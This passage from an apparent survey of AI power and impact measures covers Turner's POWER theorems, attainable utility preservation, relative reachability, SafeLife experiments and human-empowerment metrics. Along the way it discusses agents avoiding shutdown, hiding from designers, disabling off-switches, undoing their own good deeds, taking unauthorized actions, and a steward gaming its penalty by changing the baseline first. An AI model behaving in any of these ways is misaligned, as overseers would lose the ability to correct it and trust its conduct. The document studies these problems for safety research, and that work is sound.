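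These conditions are hard to meet, so Turner and colleagues also consider an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run. That average depends on the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. If one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and no other undominated pattern uses any of the same states, then for most versions of D the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal pattern. Such agents therefore tend to avoid ending up in any particular end state, including shutdown, when others are available. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on one game-over screen, while a surviving player can still choose from thousands of patterns.

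The theorems compare only two options at a time. Most versions of D may give state Y more POWER than state X, and most may give state Z more than Y, without most versions doing both. A steward might therefore have a majority for each step of a ranking but not for the whole ranking.

### Seeking POWER and maximizing it for others

The theorems are about agents that have a goal and pursue it perfectly. They don't show that people benefit when an AI maximizes POWER for them.

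Even for the agent itself, the action that leads to more POWER isn't necessarily best for most goals. Turner and colleagues prove this with an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two thirds of goals. A journey can have the same structure. Suppose one road leads to a village and then on to a crossroads between two towns, while another leads straight to the crossroads. A patient traveller can settle in the village or in either town. The village has a POWER of 3/4 because the traveller can still choose any of the three places from there, while the crossroads has a POWER of 2/3 because only the towns remain available. But for two thirds of goals, the best place is one of the towns, and going through the village only wastes time.

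An undecided traveller should probably take the road to the village anyway. Doing so wastes a little time in two cases out of three, but in the third it keeps the traveller from missing the best place altogether. The average may therefore be a better guide for undecided principals than the number of goals that favour each action.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, studied a game closer to the steward's situation. The AI doesn't know its objective until a person communicates it later. It solves the game by maximizing its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. This gives the best argument for a measure like POWER. If D matched the probability that the principals would adopt each goal, and measured success at every goal on a scale they all accepted, a high average would mean good prospects for them. But supplying those probabilities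 and scales requires value judgements.

The timing also differs, because POWER uses the best plan for each goal, as if the agent learned its goal before its next step. Suppose the steward is at the right junction and has to choose one of the three exits this year, but its principals won't decide what they want until next year. The junction's POWER is 3/4, but the steward can only guess, so it gets 1/2 on average. The steward would need to consider the POWER its principals will have when they decide, and what may happen to them before then.

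### Near-copies of a goal

In the three-option example, suppose that attaining a goal brings a reward of 1 at every later step and γ is close to 1. POWER is then roughly the average of the probabilities of attaining A, B and C, so ALLY ranks first if the three goals have equal weight.

Now suppose someone points out that value system A, which calls for many digital minds, has three variants. One calls for minds modelled on humans, another for minds modelled on animals, and the third for minds unlike any that have lived. All three need the same resources, so each has the same chances as A did. If the five value systems now get equal weight, SELL ranks first.

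| Value systems on the list | SELL | HOLD | ALLY |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Two variants of A, with B and C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Three variants of A, with B and C | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Three variants of B, with A and C | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Three variants of C, with A and B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Whoever writes the list can make any of the three options rank first by splitting the right value system into variants. Changing a scale can have the same effect. If we scored success at A from 0 to 2 and success at B and C from 0 to 1, the three options would tie, just as they do when the list has two variants of A.

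This is an old problem with the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. Suppose we know nothing about a car's colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the rule gives red a probability of 1/2. If they are "red", "blue", "green" and "any other colour", it gives red 1/4. We have to decide what counts as one possibility before we can use the rule, and knowing nothing about the colour gives us no basis for deciding. An engineer might unintentionally favour SELL by listing a dozen goals for digital minds and a single goal called "nature".

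Dividing states has a similar effect. Suppose the left end state in the tree is a standing forest and the three on the right are ways to set up a computer. If an ecologist divided the standing forest into nine conditions that its owner could choose between, the left junction's POWER would rise from 1/2 to 9/10, which is higher than the right junction's 3/4.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses this sensitivity to challenge the theorems. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave. There, the agent does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain copies of those elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. One could accept this, but then we could keep AI agents harmless by telling them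 about Dreamland. One could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike. Thorstad finds this reply more convincing, but points out that it also undermines the argument that uses the number of states to conclude that agents would avoid shutdown.

With 99 states and independent uniform rewards, Dreamland would have a POWER of 0.99. A steward that maximized POWER over such a model would lead its principals there, where they could achieve almost none of the goals people actually have.

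One could avoid this by giving similar states similar rewards. If all 99 states in Dreamland always had the same reward, its POWER would fall to 1/2. But D would then no longer treat all states alike, since that requires every pair of states to be equally similar. Someone has to decide which states resemble each other, and choosing a sensor for empowerment required the same judgement.

### Principals who are easy or hard to please

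Even if everyone agrees on how to divide the outcomes, treating them alike doesn't settle the ranking. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) shows this with an example that works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, a "veto" lets the agent rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

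Someone easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. The veto gives this person an expected value of 1, and the boost gives 5/6. Someone hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so the veto gives 1/3 and the boost gives 1/2. The distribution D can contain only easy-to-please goals, or only hard-to-please ones, and still treat all four outcomes alike. The veto has more POWER in the first case, and the boost has more in the second. If the values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, both have a POWER of 0.6.

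Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can reliably predict which of two options an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose, unless we know more about how its goals are distributed. A steward choosing between the veto and the boost is deciding whether to favour principals who mainly want to avoid a disaster or principals with a rare ideal. A distribution D that treats all outcomes alike can favour either group.

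Some comparisons don't depend on D. In Tarsney's framework, a lottery is a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. If every lottery available from one position is also available from another, the second position is at least as good for every goal, so its average can't be lower. Survival meets this condition if a living agent could produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information does too, because an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney acknowledges that real choices rarely meet this condition, since nearly every action closes off something, as SELL does.

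### Patience and skill

Choosing a discount rate requires judging how much waiting matters. Suppose an agent can choose between two end states now, or pass through an intermediate state for one step and then choose among three. With independent uniform rewards, the immediate choice has a POWER of 2/3. The delayed choice has a POWER of (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, where γ is the discount factor, and this is higher only if γ is above 2/3. If a step lasts ten years, that threshold is a discount of about 4% a year. Principals who care equally about all future generations would want the steward to wait, while those who want to enjoy the result themselves might not.

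POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best plan for its goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some plan would lead you to buy a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. In their example, an agent has an astronomical number of possible actions. At the first position, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. At the second, two actions each lead to a different rare end state, and all the others lead to a third. With uniform rewards, the second position has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, even though in practice an agent would almost certainly never discover the two actions that make the difference.

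They therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best plan the agent knows for each goal. If the agent starts at a point from which it could reach either position, its POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can find the three common end states, and 5/6 once it can find all five.

This version is more realistic, but it favours goals the agent already knows how to pursue. If an AI is good at running digital minds and bad at designing institutions, extra chips will raise its measured POWER more than extra trust will. The original version errs in the opposite direction by counting fair institutions that nobody yet knows how to build toward the steward's POWER today.

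### Do the theorems predict what agents will do?

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes between power being useful to have and being rational to pursue. Gallow says being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He then considers an agent with random desires, where each possible world has the same expected value to the agent, values are symmetric around that average, and learning the value of some worlds gives no information about the others. In a one-off choice between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the options are.

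When a decision has several stages, Gallow does find a bias toward actions that allow more choices later, which agrees with the theorems. But he argues that this isn't a bias toward power or survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent that picks a whole plan in advance will very probably start by playing, because most of the available plans begin that way.

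POWER can favour similar gambles. Suppose the safe option leads to one end state, while the gamble brings death with probability 1/6 and otherwise a choice of three end states. Suppose also that death's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, like every other state's, so that death is on average as good as any other outcome. The gamble then has an average POWER of 1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 3/4, or about 0.71, compared with 1/2 for the safe option.

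Gallow also thinks that predictions about real agents should allow them to care which action led to an outcome, and many formal results leave this out. An AI that wants to calculate digits of π may not want to stop calculating in order to seize resources. Likewise, a steward's principals might care whether it bought or seized a forest, even if it ends up with the same trees either way.

Thorstad objects to drawing conclusions from permuted goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would rob her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do, many more permutations favour crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. He adds that an agent might seek POWER to save the whales, so the theorems don't show that AI agents would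 try to disempower humanity.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this. Their vote counts every permutation equally, although some goals may be more likely than others, and designers usually try to give an AI a good goal. They reply that designers may still find it hard to specify a goal that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. In his thesis, Turner extends the results beyond optimal agents to many decision procedures that designers could redirect toward different goals by changing their parameters. He also finds that a larger proportion of parameter settings leads to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

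Tarsney offers a more limited defence. He uses random goals to represent our ignorance and doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like them. He expects the results to be most useful for predicting agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would appeal to most agents, unless they already had very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to seek it. He thinks the results may be much less predictive in a world where even the most powerful have limited influence.

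Much of this dispute concerns what AI agents will want, and a steward can set that question aside when measuring its principals' position. But Thorstad's point about counting still applies. Adding a hundred strange goals to D can change which option has the most POWER without making the principals more likely to adopt any of those goals.

### When other agents respond

The theorems describe a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. A steward's environment includes other people, whose responses affect what its principals can achieve. We can still calculate the principals' POWER if we hold fixed everyone else's policies, meaning their rules for what to do in each state.

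Suppose the principals could put a valley to any of three uses, each with an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the neighbours don't interfere, the principals' POWER is 3/4. If the neighbours block one use at random, it falls to 2/3. If they block whichever use the principals want most, the principals have to settle for their second choice, and their POWER is 1/2, even though they hold the same land in all three cases.

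POWER has an advantage over money as a measure because it can count trust that makes the neighbours less likely to interfere with the steward. But the steward has to predict the neighbours' policies, including how they will react to its growth. If it assumed that they would keep behaving as they do now, it might buy most of the world's chips and find too late that they had begun to block it.

One person's power need not reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Suppose two friends choose one of three pizzas, and each friend's value for each pizza is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If each would defer to the other, both have a POWER of 3/4. If one friend always decides, that friend has 3/4 and the other has 1/2. If they toss a coin to decide who chooses,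 each has 5/8. The total is 1.5 when they defer and 1.25 otherwise. The strategy-stealing argument concerns shares of a fixed total, so POWER can't simply replace money in it. The total of 1.5 also counts the same decision twice, since two friends who wanted different pizzas couldn't both get their way.

Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they leave open when and why seeking POWER would disempower others. The principals in the valley have a POWER of 3/4 whether their steward has obtained the neighbours' consent or made them unable to object.

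## Attainable utility: how an action changes what chosen goals can achieve

POWER is an average over goals, so it can stay the same even when an action makes one of them impossible. Suppose two goals each have an even chance of success, and an action makes one certain and the other impossible. The average is still a half. The attainable utility of a goal is its optimal value from the agent's current state. It is calculated separately for each goal, so both values would change in this example.

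Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, used these changes to discourage AI systems from doing damage that their designers hadn't thought to forbid. Their example is a factory robot whose reward function doesn't mention expensive equipment. The designers can correct the reward function after the robot breaks something, but the equipment is already broken. The robot should therefore stay able to pursue the correct goal even before anyone has specified it. Turner and colleagues' idea was that a robot that stays able to pursue a range of other goals will usually stay able to pursue the correct one too.

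Undecided principals need something similar, but the method limits how much an agent increases or decreases its own abilities, while a steward is supposed to increase the principals' abilities.

### Penalizing changes in ability

The designer first chooses n auxiliary reward functions, which needn't include the correct one. For each of them, the agent calculates Qᵢ(s, a), the most discounted reward it could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. It makes the same calculation for doing nothing, written ∅, and averages the absolute differences:

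Penalty(s, a) = (1/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximizes R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a), where R is the reward for its task and λ sets how cautious it is. This method is called attainable utility preservation. The 2019 version divides the sum of the differences by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) instead of by n, so that doubling every auxiliary reward doesn't change the penalty.

We can apply the formula to the three options with A, B and C as the auxiliary goals and HOLD as doing nothing. SELL changes the chances of success by +0.3, −0.5 and −0.1, so its penalty is 0.9/3, or 0.30. ALLY changes them by −0.1, −0.1 and +0.3, for a penalty of 0.17. If the agent's task gave it a reward of 0.2 for selling the forest, it would sell at λ = 0.5 and refuse at λ = 1.

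ALLY incurs a penalty even though it raises the average chance of success, because gains count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this rule with shutdown in mind. Suppose an agent predicts that its designers will switch it off unless it hides. It can't pursue any goal once it is off, so hiding would raise its attainable utility for nearly every auxiliary goal. Hiding would incur no penalty if only losses counted, but using absolute differences penalizes it heavily, along with most other ways for the agent to gain power.

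### Relative reachability

Attainable utility builds on relative reachability, a measure from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). Earlier methods checked only whether an agent could still return to some reference state, such as its starting state. Once the agent had broken one vase, it could never return, so it could break ninety-nine more without further penalty. Relative reachability instead considers every state the agent might want to reach.

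In a world without chance, the reachability of state y from state x is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the shortest route and γ is at most 1. If y is out of reach, its reachability is 0. Relative reachability compares the agent's actual state s with a baseline state s′, where it would otherwise have been:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where R(x; y) is the reachability of y from x, and the sum runs over all |S| states y. If γ is 1 and an action cuts the agent off from 20 states out of 100, the penalty is 0.2. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, attainable utility generalizes this by replacing "reach state y" with any reward function. Their measure also ignores gains. If we scored only the losses in the three options, SELL would have a penalty of 0.20 and ALLY one of 0.07.

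Both measures detect losses that empowerment can miss. If an agent destroys one option and creates another, it has the same number of options, so its empowerment may not change, but a penalty calculated separately for each goal still includes the loss.

But a sum over states, like POWER, depends on how someone has divided the world into states. Krakovna and colleagues observe that people usually care much more about reaching some states than others, and suggest weighting the states, with weights that an AI could learn from human feedback. This would probably help the penalty protect what people value, but undecided principals don't yet know what feedback to give.

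### What counts as doing nothing

Each measure also needs a baseline. The obvious choice is the agent's starting state, which Krakovna and colleagues tested in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal elsewhere. Once the customer eats the sushi, many states can never be reached again. Agents using either measure with this baseline took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

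One could instead use as the baseline the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem but creates another, which appears in a second test where the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline. Many of the agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

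The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once and has no reason to undo it. To account for delayed effects, the agent also has to predict what would happen if it did nothing afterwards. This baseline worked best in the 2018 experiments, but Krakovna and colleagues give a case where it fails. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

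Turner and colleagues compared several versions of their penalty on five small grids. The agent had up to 20 steps, and at each step it could move in one of four directions or stay still. Across the grids, it had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The agent had 30 auxiliary reward functions, each assigning a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state.

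| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, counting losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
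| Attainable utility, baseline of never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The agents with penalties planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of their grid. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, failed the off-switch test because it couldn't anticipate the delayed effect. The random goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough on the crate grid. Judging by the table, relative reachability seems to have failed because of its baseline and its treatment of gains. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with their choices for both.

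### From small grids to SafeLife

These grids had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The paper concluded that both measures needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation there with a single auxiliary goal. They let an agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into one number. They used that number as the auxiliary reward, though it had no intended meaning. The agent spent another million steps learning to pursue this reward, then trained on its real task with the penalty. The task rewards were for creating or removing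 certain cells and did not depend on the green patterns nearby. They scored side effects by how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those of an agent with no penalty | Reward compared with that agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
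| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells while new ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Most figures average about 20 training runs, and the researchers tested agents on the same grids they had trained on. A simpler penalty for any change from the starting grid prevented more side effects in the second and third tasks, but agents trained with it earned less reward, and usually none in the fourth. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent with the attainable-utility penalty stopped moving.

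One auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, which surprised Turner and colleagues. They suspect that attainable utility is strongly correlated across goals, so destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, including one chosen at random. If this also holds outside the grid, a steward could protect its principals' unknown goals by protecting nearly any goal. But SafeLife mainly tests whether an agent breaks things it could have left alone. Selling a forest to buy chips helps some goals and hurts others, so the correlation may not hold for such trades.

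Researchers have since applied parts of the method to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and penalizes actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default, which must still be supplied. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise measures harm against a reference action, which the designer specifies or takes from an existing policy. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects.

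According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating them, not when training them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agent did something unauthorized, such as changing the wrong record, in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The test counts any action the user didn't authorize as a side effect, so it doesn't need auxiliary goals, but the user must know what to authorize.

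### Raising attainable utility for the principals

A steward can't reverse the sign of the penalty and maximize change, because losses would then count in its favour. It would have to maximize the attainable utilities themselves. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that gets an extra reward for staying able to do tasks later. The reward is proportional to Σ F(i)Vᵢ(s), where task i is to reach one particular state, F(i) is the probability of that task, and Vᵢ(s) is the task's attainable utility from state s. Every task has the same probability, so the sum is much like POWER with one goal per state.

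In the sushi restaurant, this agent took the dish off the belt in every episode, because eaten sushi is no use for any future task. A steward with the same incentive might stop its neighbours from building on their own land, since each new house rules out a use of the land that the principals might later want.

Krakovna and colleagues fix this by giving the agent credit for a task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable if the agent had done nothing. If the environment is deterministic, the credit is the lower of the two attainable utilities. With exact calculation, the agent left the sushi alone. With a neural-network approximation, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode.

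With HOLD as the baseline, the lower-of-the-two rule gives HOLD a score of 0.60, ALLY 0.53 and SELL 0.40. No other option could score above 0.60, however much it helped all three value systems. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without chance, doing nothing always maximizes this extra reward. They wanted this result for a robot with a separate task, but a steward whose only task was to gather influence, measured this way, would have no reason to act.

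A useful rule between these two requires someone to decide which losses the steward may prevent and which gains it may seek. It seems wrong for the steward to stop a neighbour from eating lunch but fine to stop an arsonist from burning the principals' forest, though both actions preserve future options. The cases differ in what people are entitled to do, and attainable utilities contain no information about that.

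The result also depends on whose abilities the steward measures. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the future-task reward is based on the agent's own ability to complete tasks, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that both this method and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. If a steward changed the locks and kept the only key, its principals could not pursue any goal without its help, even though its own ability to pursue each goal would be unchanged.

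Krakovna and colleagues also changed the baseline they recommend between the two papers. In their new example, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, doing nothing lets the vase break, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. They now recommend comparing with a world in which the agent never acted, which is the baseline that had led other agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

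### Hubinger's test for value-neutrality

Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, doubted that such penalties would make AI systems safe but thought the mathematics could serve another purpose. He imagined splitting an AI into a goal and a procedure that finds plans for whatever goal it receives. A procedure that serves people with many different values should not help some of them more than others. If it worked well only for goals that are easy to specify, people with those goals would gain an advantage, and the strategy-stealing assumption would fail.

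To test for this, Hubinger takes a set of goals Y and calculates how much the procedure f helps each goal y in the set:

neutrality(f, Y) = standard deviation of Vᵧ(f(y)) − Vᵧ(∅), over all y in Y.

Here f(y) is the plan the procedure finds for goal y, and Vᵧ is the value of a plan according to that goal, on a scale that allows comparisons between goals. A result of 0 means every goal gains or loses the same amount. Attainable utility preservation averages the sizes of the changes, while this test measures how unequal the changes are. Hubinger's formula also used absolute values at first, but he removed them after Turner objected. With them, a procedure that raised one goal's prospects by 0.3 and lowered another's by 0.3 would have been rated perfectly neutral.

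We can apply the same calculation to each of the three actions. Measured from HOLD, SELL's changes have a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.33, while ALLY's have a mean of +0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.19. ALLY is therefore more neutral than SELL. HOLD is the most neutral, but only because it is the baseline, so its changes are all 0.

A low spread doesn't mean a large benefit. If the steward burned everything it owned and lowered all three chances by 0.5, the spread would be 0. Suppose instead that one planning procedure raises the chances for A, B and C by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, while another raises each by 0.1. The first is better for A and no worse for B or C, yet its spread is 0.19 and the second's is 0. Holders of B might still prefer the second if they had to compete with holders of A, which is the case that concerns Hubinger. But undecided principals will end up with only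 one of the three value systems, so their possible selves don't compete with each other, and they should choose the first.

Turner commented that some situations make neutrality almost impossible. Suppose half the destinations in a maze lie behind a one-way door on the left and half behind one on the right. Going through either door helps half the goals and puts the others out of reach. Hubinger's test could still give a procedure a perfect score here, because the procedure can find a separate plan for each goal, and each plan would use the door that leads to its goal. A steward acting for people who haven't picked a destination has to go through one door, and knowing that its planner is neutral won't help it choose which.

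### Changing the baseline or the list

The table compares two baselines for the three options. In the first, the forest looks after itself, so doing nothing amounts to HOLD. In the second, loggers will take the forest unless the steward pays for guards, and doing nothing leaves A, B and C with chances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. (These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.)

| Option | Average absolute change from HOLD | Spread from HOLD | Average absolute change from neglect | Spread from neglect |
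|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELL | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| HOLD | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| ALLY | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The three options have the same outcomes under both baselines, but SELL goes from the largest penalty to the smallest because the forest would have been lost anyway. The spread also no longer distinguishes between the options. A steward that wanted to sell could therefore avoid the large penalty if it stopped paying the guards first.

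The list of goals matters as much. If it contained four variants of C alongside A and B, ALLY's average absolute change from HOLD would be 0.23 and SELL's 0.20. Extra variants of C make ALLY look better under POWER but more disruptive here, because the penalty treats their gains as changes to avoid. If the list left out B, both averages would be 0.20.

Goals that nobody can affect are also a problem. One reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that a list including both paperclips and perpetual motion machines would make any effective procedure look biased, since no procedure can help with the machines. If a procedure raised the chances for A, B and C by 0.2 each, adding one impossible goal would increase the spread from 0 to 0.09. The reader thought rescaling the goals might help but didn't know how. Hubinger's list of unsolved problems includes the need for a set containing every value people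 care about and the lack of any experiments.

### Is impact value-laden?

Hubinger argues that to give an AI the right objective, an impact penalty would have to capture basically everything people might care about, and he doesn't see what the penalty would then add. Another critic argues that either "impact" depends on values, or a penalty on it will fail to prevent some catastrophe, or the penalty will stop the AI from doing anything useful. The critic points out that if people had cared enormously about no machine ever beating them at Go, a program that did so would have been a catastrophe, even though it left nearly everything else in the world unchanged.

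Turner replied by asking the critics for an example of a terrible outcome for the world that has little impact by his measure, and said he had yet to see one. His reply has some force for catastrophes such as human extinction, which would probably involve an AI gaining a great deal of power. An AI cannot gain that power without greatly changing what it can achieve, so penalizing that change might stop the AI from gaining power, whatever people value.

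Other disasters might look much like progress. AI systems could make the world change faster until people no longer understood it well enough to steer it, even if no single action had an unusual impact. Turner thought that limiting each system's influence would at least slow this down.

The reply is much weaker for principals who come to love one forest. Suppose the steward's list contains a thousand goals and only one concerns that forest. An action that takes this goal from certain to impossible and leaves the others unchanged produces an average absolute change of 0.001. The steward could give the forest more weight, but it would need a reason to choose that forest over the other things its principals might come to love.

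## Power as the number of goals a person can reach

Attainable utility preservation protects an agent's own abilities, so a steward that kept the only key could score well while its principals could do nothing without it. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, instead wanted AI systems to track what people can do. Their preprint *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposed a measure that is roughly the number of goals a person can reach. A second preprint, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derived most of the measure's formula from axioms. Both are unusually relevant to undecided principals because the AI they describe doesn't know what people want and doesn't try to guess.

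### From goals to bits

In this approach, a goal is the set of all states in which it counts as attained. For example, the goal "the old forest is standing in 2100" is the set of all states of the world in 2100 that include the forest, whatever else they include. The goal family contains the goals that the AI considers possible for a person.

For each goal g, the AI estimates the person's capability c(s, g), which is the probability that they would attain g from state s if they pursued it, discounted for delay. If s already belongs to g, the capability is 1. If the world has reached an end state outside g, it is 0. Otherwise,

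c(s, g) = γ × the expected value of c(s′, g),

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ at 0.99, someone who is certain to attain a goal in three steps has a capability of 0.99³, or 0.97.

The calculation uses a model of how a person with that goal would behave, so unlike POWER, it doesn't have to assume that people find the best plan. It also takes the AI's policy as given, so if the steward would never hand over the key, its principals' capabilities are low no matter how much the steward owns.

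A person's goal-attainment power is then

W = log₂ Σ c(s, g)^ζ,

summed over the goal family, with an exponent ζ above 1. Someone who can attain any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits. At ζ = 2, a goal they would attain half the time adds only a quarter to the sum.

With A, B and C as the goal family and no discounting, the sum for SELL at ζ = 2 is 0.9² + 0.1² + 0.5² = 1.07, which gives 0.10 bits. HOLD scores 0.11 bits and ALLY 0.39. One goal that a person is sure to attain scores 0 bits, so by this measure SELL and HOLD leave the principals with the equivalent of little more than one sure goal, and ALLY leaves them with the equivalent of about 1.3.

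### What each axiom fixes

Heitzig and Potham first impose six conditions on capability. One is that capability is 0 only if the person has no chance of attaining the goal. These conditions leave two functions undetermined, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest form for pragmatic reasons. They then impose seven conditions on power, which together determine everything in the formula except the exponent and the unit.

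| Condition | What it requires | What it adds to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the capabilities matter, and not which goal has which | The same function f applies to every goal |
| Monotonicity | Raising any capability raises power, without jumps | f is continuous and increasing |
| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which has more power | Power depends on the sum of the f(c) |
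| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal with a capability of 0 changes nothing | f(0) = 0 |
| Reliability preference | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | f curves upward |
| Delay invariance | Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor doesn't change which situation has more power | f(c) is proportional to c^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Additivity | Power over two unconnected parts of life is the sum of the power over each | The logarithm |

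Additivity is easiest to see when outcomes are certain. If someone can give a lamp any of four colours and set a valve to any of eight positions, they can bring about 32 combinations. Their power is 5 bits, with 2 from the lamp and 3 from the valve. Taking the logarithm never changes how one person's options rank, but it matters when we combine the power of several people. The condition on unreachable goals means that adding an impossible goal, such as a perpetual motion machine, has no effect here, whereas it made a planner look biased in Hubinger's test for neutrality.

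Neutrality and monotonicity are enough to rank ALLY above SELL. In descending order, the chances are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 under ALLY, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 under SELL. Because neutrality requires us to ignore which value system has which chance, we compare the lists position by position, and ALLY is at least as good at every position. Holders of A still do much better under SELL, so the neutrality axiom gives us even-handed neutrality but brings us no closer to unanimous neutrality.

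Reliability preference is the hardest condition to accept for undecided principals. Heitzig and Potham defend it on the grounds that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. If the tosses involve four different outcomes, the first person has 1 bit at ζ = 2 and the second has 0. That seems right for people who know what they want and can plan around it. But a person who is equally likely to end up wanting any of the four outcomes has a one in two chance of getting what they want either way, so they have no reason to prefer the certain outcomes unless they also dislike risk.

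Under the axiom, a steward should also give up on hard goals in favour of easy ones. If goal A has a 0.7 chance of being reached and goal B has a 0.5 chance, moving 0.2 from B to A raises the sum of squares from 0.74 to 0.90. But the difficulty of a goal is not evidence of how likely the principals are to adopt it. The button with a 10% chance of restoring a lost forest, which had about 0.05 bits of empowerment, scores even lower on this measure. It gives its owner 0.01 bits if the two possible goals are a restored forest and no forest.

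### Why the exponent is 2

The axioms allow any exponent ζ above 1. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2, mainly for symmetry. In a situation with k possible goals, exactly one of which will come about, a person who can bring about whichever one they choose has power log₂ k. If one particular goal will come about whatever the person does, their power is 0. If chance picks one of the k goals with equal probability, their power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham interpret the first case as an all-powerful person and the last as an all-powerful nature. They think the two should be equally far from 0, which requires ζ = 2. With four goals, the three cases then score 2, 0 and −2 bits.

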